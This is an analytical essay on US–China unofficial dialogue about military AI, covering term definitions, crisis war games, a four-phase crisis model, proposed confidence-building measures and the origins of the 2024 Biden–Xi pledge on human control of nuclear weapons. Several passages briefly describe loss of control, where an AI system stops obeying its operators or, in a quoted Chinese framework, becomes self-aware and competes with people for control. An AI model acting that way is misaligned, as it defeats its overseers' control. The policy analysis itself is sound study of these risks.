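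Those views date from January 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In his essay for the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu no longer predicts that current methods will fall short, and instead treats the question as an open dispute between scientists. He calls the timing of AGI unpredictable and argues that governments must approach AGI as a strategic matter. He now focuses on the different routes the two countries are taking. In his account, the United States relies on a few large companies to build ever more capable models, while China spreads computing power, data and applications through its economy, and China's strategy documents do not use the term AGI.

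Like Lu, other Chinese participants take very advanced AI seriously. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced systems among the risks the two countries share. The safety framework that Li quotes in his glossary entry goes further than Sun or the American entry, and includes the possibility that AI could suddenly leap in intelligence, become self-aware and compete with people for control.

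Schneider thought the debate over whether a system counts as AGI was partly academic. In her view, the important question is when leaders come to believe that a system is good enough to trust with strategic decisions. Leaders in Washington and Beijing could reach that belief at different times, however experts define AGI.

### What a glossary can do if it binds nobody

Brookings states that none of these definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them. That may already be happening to the American entry on autonomous weapons, which quotes the 2023 text of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Americans also use these terms less consistently than a glossary suggests.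 Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people in the US debate routinely mix up semi-autonomous, supervised and lethal autonomous systems.

Governments and companies also choose words that serve their interests. In a September 2025 CISS article, Dong wrote that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" portrays American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China prefers to call AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. If each side picks its terms for such reasons, explaining the terms will not make either side give them up.

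The main reply is that a misread word can itself cause trouble. Forrest made a version of this argument at the webinar and even credited the glossary with the presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Xiao's 2026 essay offers a more careful basis for it, which is that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack. In the same collection, Qi Haotian proposes that the two countries agree in advance on what to tell each other quickly during an AI incident, such as when it happened, which sector it affected, whether someone may have faked the signs, and what each side is doing to contain it.

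If Beijing used such an arrangement to warn Washington of a "loss of control", officials in Washington, going by the American entry, would think an AI system had stopped obeying its operators. The Chinese sender might mean that terrorists had used an AI model to design a pathogen. The response would be to isolate computers in the first case and to find people and laboratories in the second, and hours spent on the wrong one could be harmful. Even a nonbinding glossary helps here, provided that the officials who write and read the message know about the difference.

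But a glossary can't make anyone believe the message. American officers could understand what their Chinese counterparts mean by "malfunction" and still suspect a lie. The argument also rests on imagined cases, since none of the participants cites a real crisis that began with a misread AI term. The benefit to negotiators is easier to see. Qi, who belonged to the Chinese working group, accurately describes Directive 3000.09 in his essay as a form of restraint that relies on human judgment and senior review. An American negotiator who knows the Chinese position equally well would ask, before welcoming a proposed ban, whether it covers only weapons with all five characteristics.

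## Crisis exercises and a model of how military AI could start a crisis

The teams use invented crises in their exercises because there has been no real AI crisis between the two countries to study. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman warns of "sleepwalking" into a conflict, and the exercises are one way to work out what that would look like. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of them, described them at the Brookings webinar in January 2025.

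### How the exercises work

Schneider described the early exercises as relatively simple hypotheticals for the two teams to discuss. She wanted to get people away from their usual scripts, and few people have a prepared position on a newly invented event. She recalls that the first set already included a case about AI and the use of nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and found that it was. Other scenarios covered AI-enabled disinformation and the accidental use of conventional weapons that rely on AI.

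Later, when they met in person, the participants played games in mixed teams of Americans and Chinese. Each team dealt with a mistake by an AI system that threatened to widen a conventional war. Schneider made sure the text didn't reveal which country's system had made the mistake. If a scenario had a Chinese drone sinking an American ship, the Chinese players would probably spend their time defending China. Without the names, everyone has to consider both the government whose software failed and the one that lost sailors.

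Using mixed teams leaves out the hard part of a real crisis, when the two governments would be on opposite sides and would struggle to believe each other.

Participants in separate unofficial talks in Thailand in May 2024 had addressed this directly. A former American official told DefenseScoop about a role-play between two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The players had to show that the algorithm had gone wrong and that nobody had intended the death. They soon saw that in a tense moment neither country would believe this explanation unless the one at fault had already done an enormous amount of work on safety standards and on being open about its systems.

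In the American official's view, this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The official also remembers a Chinese participant, possibly joking, who proposed a "75% safety level" for weapons and said the remaining risk amounted to one dead American.

### What the players say they learned

Lu Chuanying played in the Brookings–Tsinghua games and told the webinar that the most impressive part was the discussion among people with very different backgrounds. He came away thinking that AI would bring commanders better information faster, but also new uncertainties that could lead to escalation. He said almost everyone kept returning to the need for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system does. He concluded that countries should hold back in developing and using military AI. These views are sensible but fairly common, and Lu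 could have held them before he played.

The teams may have learned more from the choice of scenarios than from playing them out. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each had to decide which dangers it most wanted to discuss, so the other could see what its counterparts feared. Schneider said the differences between the American and Chinese proposals revealed a lot about where each side saw the biggest dangers. She didn't say what those differences were, though they would be among the most useful things the dialogue could publish.

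Neither institution has released the results of the games. In their June 2026 collection, Xiao and colleagues list research reports and three reports on terminology as the dialogue's output after 14 rounds. The list does not include the exercises.

Other organisers have disclosed more. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises two scenarios that Chinese and European experts discussed. In one, AI that advises naval commanders misidentifies a civilian vessel. The other concerns who is accountable when an AI weapon on land has unintended effects. In a separate project, *AI GONE AWRY Game*, Schneider, with Lamparth and Trinkunas, had players from government, the military, industry and academia decide how to use a new AI tool as tension over Taiwan rose. The Hoover Institution's archive has a record of the game.

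Even a full record of the dialogue's games would leave many questions unanswered, because results depend on who plays and what the designer includes. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Earlier research, some of it by Schneider, had led them to expect escalation. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, so League and Dawson raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. People can use a game to discover a route to war they had not considered, but not to estimate how likely that route is.

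### Sisson's four phases

Melanie Sisson, a member of the American delegation, tries to describe all such crises with one simple model in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. She thinks most discussion of military AI is either too technical for policymakers to use or too abstract to yield general principles. Brookings published her model with replies from Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian.

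The exchange most likely appeared in November 2025. CISS posted Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), her reply to Sisson, on 18 November, two days after the Dubai round ended. The reply mentions the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, so the exchange can't be much older than the posting.

Sisson's main concern is harm to civilians. She separates "governance", which makes a crisis less likely, from "preparedness", which limits the damage if one happens anyway. An AI-powered military crisis, in her definition, is an interaction between states that passes through four phases. An imagined accident at sea shows how they fit together:

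1. Initiation: a military AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. Here, a navy's recognition software labels a fishing boat as a hostile patrol craft.
2. Action: the system does something that other countries can observe. An armed drone boat opens fire.
3. Effect: the action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment. Six fishermen die.
4. Response: the harmed country tries to limit the damage, confronts the forces it blames, or retaliates. It sends warships to the area.

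The warships may carry their own AI systems, which can also fail or provoke someone. Sisson warns that a crisis can then spiral, as one country's response starts the next round.

The fishermen's government sees only what happens from the second phase onwards. It knows that a drone boat fired, but not whether the cause was bad software or an order to shoot, and its response depends heavily on which it believes.

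Sisson lists seven possible causes, of which three are technical failures and four are government uses. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | An error that engineers can identify | Software trained on too few pictures of fishing boats takes one for a warship |
| Technical failure | An error they cannot identify, because the model is opaque or malicious | A targeting system picks strange targets and nobody can find out why |
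| Technical failure | A signal that nature has distorted | A solar storm corrupts the satellite data behind a missile warning |
| Government use | Intentional disruption | One country floods the other's surveillance system with false radar signals |
| Government use | Intentional destruction | An AI-guided missile destroys a radar station |
| Government use | Accidental or unauthorised disruption | Jamming during an exercise blinds a neighbour's drones |
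| Government use | Accidental or unauthorised destruction | An officer launches an armed drone without orders |

The list is helpful, but some of its categories are rather broad. It puts an accident in the same category as an officer who disobeys orders, although a government would explain the two to a rival very differently. It also omits non-state actors, whom Sun includes in a proposal to sort risks by who or what starts them.

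### Three ways to rank the dangers

Two governments can't work on every possible crisis at once, so Sisson asks how they might agree on which to address first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness. All the figures below are invented.

| Event | Probability | Seriousness | Score | Score if B is ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a patrol drone hits a crewed aircraft | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
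| B: an AI system falsely reports a nuclear attack | 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C: jamming brings down a surveillance drone | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the first set of figures, the false warning of a nuclear attack is by far the most urgent problem. If its probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, it drops from first to last, behind a lost drone. It ranks first only if its probability is above 0.0002.

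Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate these probabilities, even for broad categories of crisis. Experience won't settle the question soon either. If the figures are chances per year, a decade without a false warning would have a probability of about 99% under the higher estimate and 99.9% under the lower one, so it would provide almost no evidence about which was right. An American and a Chinese analyst who disagreed only about this probability could still set opposite priorities.

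Sun agrees that militaries lack the data and proposes that they log every case in which an AI system's decision differs sharply from what its operators expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Years of such logs would give reasonable estimates for common failures like C, but would help much less with B, where the estimate matters most.

Sisson's second method uses a count of scenarios instead of probabilities. For each kind of system, such as surveillance or cyber tools, analysts count the foreseeable scenarios in which it could start a crisis. The kind with the most scenarios gets the most attention. Sisson accepts that nobody can foresee them all. The count also depends on how finely analysts divide the scenarios. For example, a drone collision could count as one scenario, or as ten if they list each stretch of sea separately.

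Her third method ranks systems by how soon they will be ready for military use. Sun considers this the most practical of the three because it directs attention to systems that armed forces are about to deploy. But Sun warns that an "immature" technology could suddenly enter service while attention is elsewhere, and therefore suggests that governments deal first with systems close to deployment and keep watching the others.

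That seems the best of the options, although it still requires judging how serious each risk is, because a false nuclear warning deserves attention even if the software that could cause it is years away. Sisson allows for such combinations and doesn't claim that any method is best. The question was still open in February 2026, when CISS listed "AI risk stratification" among the main subjects of the Munich round.

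### Why military AI is hard to verify

In his reply, Kahl discusses what the two countries could do once they had agreed on priorities. He begins with a problem he calls "double distinguishability". Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, because software that could carry out a cyberattack may sit on both civilian and military networks. It is also hard to tell a weapon that contains AI from one that doesn't. Two drones can look identical from a satellite even if a pilot chooses the targets for one and software chooses them for the other. A software update could turn the first kind into the second overnight.

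Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but they would also learn how the weapon works and perhaps how to defeat it. Kahl expects fear of spying to deter one or both governments from agreements that need this much openness.

Sun raises a similar difficulty with nuclear weapons. Many missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and some satellites relay messages for both kinds of mission. Whether or not AI is involved, a country that detects a launch may not know if the attack is nuclear or conventional.

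*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, noting that AI is digital and that advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters. It suggests that it may be too early for arms control and instead recommends confidence-building measures, such as notifying a rival of exercises or exchanging information. These measures reduce the chance that rivals misread each other, without limiting anyone's weapons.

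At the webinar, Lu said that governments had spent years working on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but it was hard to verify who was keeping them, so states ended up accusing one another of breaking them. He hopes AI will be different because safety is a more technical subject on which both sides want the same thing. He may be right about civilian AI, but Kahl's argument suggests that norms for AI weapons could easily end the same way as those for cyberspace.

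### Kahl's eight proposals

A treaty looks distant. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told an audience at Tsinghua that a major global convention on military AI was unlikely in the short term, according to Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'*. Horowitz writes in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China were less engaged at a recent summit on the subject. Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth having even if nothing larger followed, and offers eight to explore. He doesn't say how either country would check them, so the last column is an assessment based on the difficulties he describes.

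| Measure | What the countries would exchange | Could they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A joint catalogue of AI failures and incidents | Categories, sorted by Sisson's three methods | Little to check |
| Shared definitions of dangerous AI-enabled actions | Wording for Sisson's four government uses | Little to check |
| Information on testing | Principles and descriptions of procedures, but no code | They can read the documents, but not confirm that units follow them |
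| Notice of exercises that use AI, such as drone swarms | Advance notice, then a report on safety lessons | Partly: satellites may see the exercise, but not what the AI did or what the report leaves out |
| Standard procedures for when AI causes unintended effects | Agreed forms of message, and a warning when something happens | They can rehearse the procedure, but not confirm that a warning is true |
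| Protection of official channels against AI fakes | Ways to verify text and voice, and a pledge not to fake messages | Largely, for the verification; much less for the pledge |
| Human approval of any weapon use in peacetime encounters | A pledge | Not from outside |
| No use of AI to interfere with nuclear command and communications | A pledge | Hardly: a victim may detect an intrusion without knowing who did it or whether AI helped |

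The exchange on testing is probably the easiest of these to start, since track II experts have already written model practices for testing military AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a similar step for the official talks, a modest exchange of technical best practices without an arms-control-style negotiation. The weakness of such an exchange is that either country could share a document describing excellent testing that it doesn't carry out.

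Protecting official channels looks like the best proposal on the list. Suppose an American commander receives a call during a standoff at sea, in the voice of a Chinese admiral who threatens to attack. If the two militaries have agreed on a way to verify callers, the commander can find out whether the call is real. Neither side has to reveal anything about its weapons, and both can test the arrangement when there is no crisis.

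In her essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Dong Ting makes a related proposal for fakes that reach the public first. She suggests that the two governments give themselves a few hours to consult before either responds politically to an incident involving AI-generated content. She compares this with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. Dong argues that diplomats, who needed a faster channel then, now need time, because a fake video takes minutes to make and experts may need days or weeks to expose it.

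The pledge on human approval covers situations in which a crisis could easily begin, such as one country's fighters intercepting the other's aircraft. It is also among the hardest to verify, because a missile's wreckage doesn't show whether a pilot or a program decided to fire. The weapon's internal records might show this, but handing them over could reveal how it finds its targets. The pledge could still help within each country, where officers would have a clear rule to follow and lawyers could ask whether a new system complied.

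Kahl's last measure, a promise not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems, would extend the presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The danger it addresses is serious, because such an attack could make a government think it was about to lose control of its weapons. But each side would be relying almost entirely on the other's word.

### Human control in name only

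Engineers distinguish a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in, and one "out of the loop". In a reply, Sun would insist on one of the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and supply systems run with less supervision. Sun also warns, in a point that affects several of the proposals above, that in many systems that officially have a human in or on the loop, the person gives only "formal approval or symbolic oversight" and has little real chance to intervene.

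If an officer had four seconds to accept or reject a target chosen by the software, and pressed "accept" as on the previous 200 occasions, that would satisfy the wording of Kahl's pledge, which requires "affirmative human authorization". It would also satisfy the players who kept calling for a human in the loop, but it would do very little to stop a mistaken attack.

Sun thinks countries must be able to show that their human control is real, but doesn't explain how one military could show this to another. Testing information might help a little if it included how much time operators get and how often they overrule the machine. Militaries would probably consider those numbers sensitive too.

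### Is the problem mistrust or ambition?

Xiao focuses more on why the two countries are building these systems than on the mechanics of a crisis. She sees a security dilemma, an idea that the American political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950. In such a dilemma, each country arms only to protect itself, but the other can't be sure of that, and this uncertainty leads to the kind of arms-race spiral that worried Meserole. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward". She suggests that the two countries stop treating AI as a zero-sum contest and cooperate first on less sensitive matters, such as safety principles.

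Her examples are somewhat one-sided. She discusses American export controls, investment screening and technology alliances at some length, but mentions China's military rise only in passing. American readers would want an account of why each side fears the other to include China's military AI.

Xiao and Sun also both call for "red lines", but they mean different things by the term. Sun means military uses of AI that both countries would give up, while Xiao means subjects too sensitive for the countries to cooperate on. A US–China glossary would not have caught this difference, because the two work on the same project at CISS.

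Qi Haotian disagrees with Xiao's diagnosis. In his chapter on military AI in the 2026 CISS collection, he argues that the situation is worse than a security dilemma because both countries hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour, not merely to protect what they have. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

This difference affects what talks can achieve. In a pure security dilemma, each country would stop if it were sure the other would too, so reassurance can solve the problem. If Qi is right, a well-informed and fully reassured government might still carry on because it wants the advantage. Both countries' plans seem to support Qi. In his account, Washington is speeding up military AI to preserve its lead, and Beijing wants a world-class military by mid-century. Confidence-building measures could still prevent accidents between such rivals, but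 they would not end the race.

Qi also describes how the danger grows with the level at which a military uses AI. He thinks a failure in individual weapons or logistics has relatively limited effects, though they can spread. When AI helps run a whole theatre of war, combining intelligence from many sources and directing strikes, events may move faster than commanders can follow. At the nuclear level, better surveillance could help one country find the other's missiles. The weaker country might then fear losing its weapons unless it used them first.

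That last danger doesn't fit Sisson's model very well, because her crises begin when a system fails or a government uses one provocatively. In Qi's scenario, the surveillance system may work perfectly and its owner may have no plan to attack, yet the other country's fear could still cause a crisis. Qi (2026) first set out this argument on 12 June 2026 in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*. The CISS version adds a sentence calling for principles such as no first use of nuclear weapons, which would address the fear more directly than any rule about AI.

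Qi would limit his proposed channel for AI incidents to establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The two sides would leave blame for later. In Sisson's terms, they would use the channel between the action and the response, while the harmed country is deciding what it has just seen. The two governments agreed on their own incident channel in September 2026.

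Qi wants the United States and China to go further and treat military AI as a core issue in their security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. Sun, writing in the same collection, advises against rushing into substantive military talks and would focus on principles the two countries have already accepted. Only months earlier, Sun's reply to Sisson had recommended advance notice of AI deployments and joint crisis simulations. Sun now argues that nuclear and other strategic weapons are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, and sees more room for cooperation outside the military.

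## How an unofficial idea reaches a president: human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting during Biden's presidency, that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had published the same principle that April. No other idea from the dialogue has reached the top of both governments so visibly, so this is the best case for testing whether unofficial talks can affect policy.

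### From a private room to a government office

In answer to sceptics, Edelman first concedes to Hass on the Brookings podcast that "we are not the government", "for better and for worse". He says the participants can explore "ideas of ways in which there can be overlap in policy".

The advantage of raising the idea unofficially is what Edelman calls deniability. An American official who proposes a joint pledge on nuclear weapons has made an offer on behalf of the United States. Chinese officials will ask what the United States wants in return, allies will ask why they weren't consulted, and a refusal will be embarrassing. If a professor makes the same proposal and the Chinese professors dislike it, neither government has offered or refused anything. If they like it, both governments can hear about it and take their time deciding whether to adopt it.

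He also argued that officials are too busy for long studies. An idea that has survived several rounds of argument between Americans and Chinese reaches them with the obvious objections answered.

An idea can also reach the government through a participant who joins it. Think-tank scholars in Washington often take government jobs when a new administration arrives, and one who had taken part in the dialogue would already know what the Chinese experts think. But Kahl, Fu and Xiao all moved the other way, from office into the dialogue. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023. The principle he and the Chinese experts agreed on was already American policy, so he may have brought the government's idea to the experts.

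In China, written reports may matter more. The organisers sent summaries to government departments, and CISS describes track II as a way to build "expert consensus that can eventually support official talks".

Human control of nuclear weapons suits this process well. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that unofficial talks on AI could spread technical knowledge to a rival or reveal how advanced a country's systems are. They consider agreement on "red lines" one of the safer topics. An American and a Chinese expert can agree that a president must decide on a nuclear launch without discussing how either country's warning software works.

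### What the presidents agreed

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words in English, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it.

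The surrounding sentences differ more. In the American account, the presidents also agreed on the need to address AI risks, improve AI safety, and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account includes none of these points. It mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good for all" before the sentence on nuclear weapons. Beijing was evidently willing to publish the nuclear principle, but not a broader statement about military AI.

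The principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information on which a leader would base it. If an AI system misread satellite data and reported an incoming attack, a president who then ordered retaliation would still have kept human control in the sense agreed at Lima. Experts in both countries want to keep some role for AI. An American commission on AI thought the technology should help with early warning, and CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

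Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he defended the statement on human control of these weapons as a starting point. The danger he saw was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never agree on anything in this field.

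The same American commission had offered a stronger reason for such pledges in 2021. It accepted that nobody could verify them, but argued that a country has less reason to build a risky automated system if it is confident that its rivals are not building one. The commission called this a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side is tempted to cheat even when it trusts the other. The commission's argument works only if both sides would prefer to hold back. The commission also noted that the argument does not apply to a leader who trusts a machine more than people to carry out a launch order, and a pledge would do little to change such a leader's mind.

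The agreement also depended on the next administration. Sullivan said he had no assurances that Donald Trump would carry it forward. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) was still urging Trump to reaffirm the commitment and to have experts from both governments work on AI in nuclear operations.

### Who claims the credit

At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said that the experts had agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch decisions. He was "proud to say" that the two presidents had since endorsed this principle. Both statements are true. Kahl did not say that the experts' agreement led to the presidents' endorsement, though a listener could easily assume that it did.

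Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks, went much further a few minutes later, saying that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is very unlikely, because Brookings published the glossary on 30 August 2024, only 11 weeks before Lima. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the governments must have started by the autumn of 2023. Also, none of the first six terms in the glossary concerns nuclear command.

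Meserole made a more modest claim. He had hoped that norms agreed between the two countries would later spread to others, and he said there was now "some evidence" for this. The Lima agreement may be evidence that two rivals can agree on a norm, but it doesn't show where the norm came from.

Other writers credit the dialogue with helping to bring about the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says the dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for that meeting, and an article on China-US Focus credits track II channels with laying a foundation for talks between the governments. The dialogue's organisers certainly intended this. But in a PBS interview, Sullivan said that he and his Chinese counterpart prepared the proposal for the two presidents in a series of high-level meetings. Both accounts could be right,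 since officials might have been more willing to discuss the subject after hearing that experts could do so calmly. None of these writers names an official who was persuaded in this way.

### An older policy and a year of pressure

The American half of the agreement can be explained without the dialogue. Congress had set up the commission mentioned above, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, calls on Washington to state publicly that only people can authorise nuclear use, and to press Russia and China for the same commitment. It describes human authorisation as existing US policy and cites a Pentagon handbook, under which any use of nuclear weapons needs the president's explicit authorisation.

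In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly took a similar position in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and they too called this long-standing policy.

The Arms Control Association, an American non-governmental group, also has a claim to some of the credit. It reports that one of its fellows organised a consultation with the NSCAI in 2020, that the commission adopted the group's recommendations, and that the commission's report then influenced the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy (Arms Control Association, 2023). This claim at least identifies a meeting and two documents, but it has the same weakness as the claims for the dialogue, because the government says it held the policy all along.

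American officials then spent more than a year trying to get China to make the same commitment. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan suggested that the five recognised nuclear powers could work on keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for nuclear weapons (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, 2023). By that November, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) treated nuclear command as a likely subject for the official talks. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment (The Japan Times, 2024).

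Dean had some contact with the dialogue's circle. The Arms Control Association's *2023 Annual Meeting Program* (2023) lists him and Meserole on the same panel about AI in nuclear command, on the afternoon of Sullivan's speech. They had a chance to exchange ideas, but the programme can't show whether either influenced the other, and the American position was by then at least two years old.

It is harder to explain why China agreed. On 5 April 2024, Brookings published the experts' common understanding that humans must make the final decision on nuclear weapons. The two governments met in Geneva the next month. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing rejected the principle at that meeting. It also reported that Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who led the American delegation, said in June that China did not accept it. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should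 control nuclear arms* reports instead that the Geneva talks probably didn't cover the issue. Chhabra attended the talks, so his account deserves more weight.

If he is right, the Chinese experts had publicly accepted something their government was still refusing. Supporters of track II could say that experts are supposed to go first, and that officials followed seven months later. A sceptic could reply that the experts' agreement was a poor guide to what Beijing would do, since an American negotiator who relied on it in May would have been disappointed.

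China's position had apparently not changed by that autumn. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to join a declaration on the same subject at a summit in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing's decision-making. When pressed again, he pointed out that the presidents had reached no such agreement when they met at Woodside, California, a year earlier, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

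Sullivan writes in his 2026 article that Chinese officials were generally suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would separate Beijing from Moscow. On this account, the difficulty was largely diplomatic. MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that both countries already intended to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons for their own reasons, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

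The dialogue could still have played a small but real part. Chinese scholars who had spent years with the Americans could have told officials in Beijing that the proposal was sincere and not a way to learn about Chinese forces. This might have reduced the suspicion Sullivan describes, although it would have done nothing about Russia. No official on either side has said this happened. In the same article, Sullivan calls track II talks valuable, but he doesn't link them to Lima, and he insists there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments.

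Based on the public evidence, official pressure and negotiation are the better explanation. They began before the experts published their common understanding on nuclear weapons and dealt with exactly this principle, and the person who directed them has described them.

### The UN's cyber experts

Edelman compares track II with the UN expert group on cybersecurity, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ. The UN convened six of these groups between 2004 and 2021. It chose the countries, 15 at first and 25 by the end, and each government named its own expert, usually a diplomat or other official. The experts could adopt a report only by consensus, and two groups, in 2005 and 2017, ended without adopting one.

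The reports, like agreements reached in track II talks, bind nobody. But a government's expert normally works under instructions, so much of the bargaining between states takes place inside the group. A government whose diplomat has approved a text can decline to follow it later, but can hardly claim the "total deniability" that Edelman sees as the main attraction of track II. The approval also shows other governments that it finds the text acceptable. An official can learn from an agreement between Brookings and Tsinghua experts only that some well-informed people in the other country find an idea reasonable, and the Geneva talks suggest that their government may disagree.

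The UN reports also have a recognised route to higher levels. In the summer of 2015, one group's report proposed 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. That September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments welcomed the report by name. In December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by it. These steps can be traced in public documents, but neither government's account of the Lima meeting mentions the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

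### What the Cold War talks can show

Edelman cites the American and Soviet governments' conduct during the Cold War as a precedent. The unofficial meetings between the two countries' scientists are a closer parallel to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, especially the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Many of the scientists also advised their governments.

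In the best-known case, American scientists argued at meetings in the 1960s that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous, because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Many of their Soviet colleagues found it bizarre to object to a purely defensive weapon. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reacted the same way when American leaders made the argument to him in 1967. But in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

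The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced this idea in a 1992 article, from American strategists through the scientists' meetings to Soviet policy. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is more detailed and draws on interviews and Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War. Evangelista followed the scientists' efforts on missile defence, nuclear testing and conventional forces under several Soviet leaders. People with similar arguments had much more success under Mikhail Gorbachev than under earlier leaders. Evangelista attributes this to the Soviet system, which offered outsiders very few routes to the top but let a leader who accepted an idea impose it on everyone else.

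The clearest example dates from 1986, when American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. They worked under a private agreement between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who championed the project on the Soviet side, also advised Gorbachev. Moscow had long resisted foreign monitoring on its territory, but the scientists began monitoring without waiting for a treaty.

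These studies show clearly that an idea travelled, who carried it and whether a leader heard it, but they give much weaker evidence of what the leader would have done without it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had struggled with its own missile defence system around Moscow, and the United States was building one that Soviet leaders wanted to limit. Those were reasons to sign a treaty whatever the scientists said. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and may have sought out scientists who already agreed with him.

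Selection is also a problem, because historians are more likely to study talks that were followed by a treaty than talks that were not. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study of unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, helps correct for this. Kaye divides the process into changing the participants' views, spreading the ideas more widely at home, and getting officials to adopt them. The dialogues did best at changing participants' views and had little direct effect on policy.

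The participants' accounts of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue fit that pattern, because they include plenty about what the participants learned from each other but little about what officials did with it. In China, as in the political system Evangelista studied, a small leadership makes the important decisions. If the same logic applies, the number of experts at each round matters less than whether one or two of them can reach Xi's advisers. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, would be an obvious candidate, but there is no public record of her raising this subject with them.

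### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a Chinese government document from before Lima that cited the experts' conclusions as a reason to accept the American proposal. The summary reports that the organisers sent to government departments would be a good place to start, especially if they are dated. The experts announced their common understanding in April 2024 but haven't said when they reached it. If they reached it in 2020, Chinese officials had years to absorb the idea, whereas by early 2024 the governments were already negotiating.

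Testimony from a Chinese official would help almost as much. American officials can explain why Washington wanted the statement, but that was always fairly clear. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that they would have to ask Beijing about its reasons.

In a footnote to the NSCAI chapter, the commission notes that Chinese experts had recently taken an active part in several track II dialogues on military AI. It treats this as a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks, and recommends that Washington pursue them. The footnote doesn't name the dialogues, but the Brookings–Tsinghua talks were under way at the time. An official American body therefore did use track II, but for information about China's intentions rather than for policy ideas.

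The wording of the Lima statement offers another clue, though a weak one.

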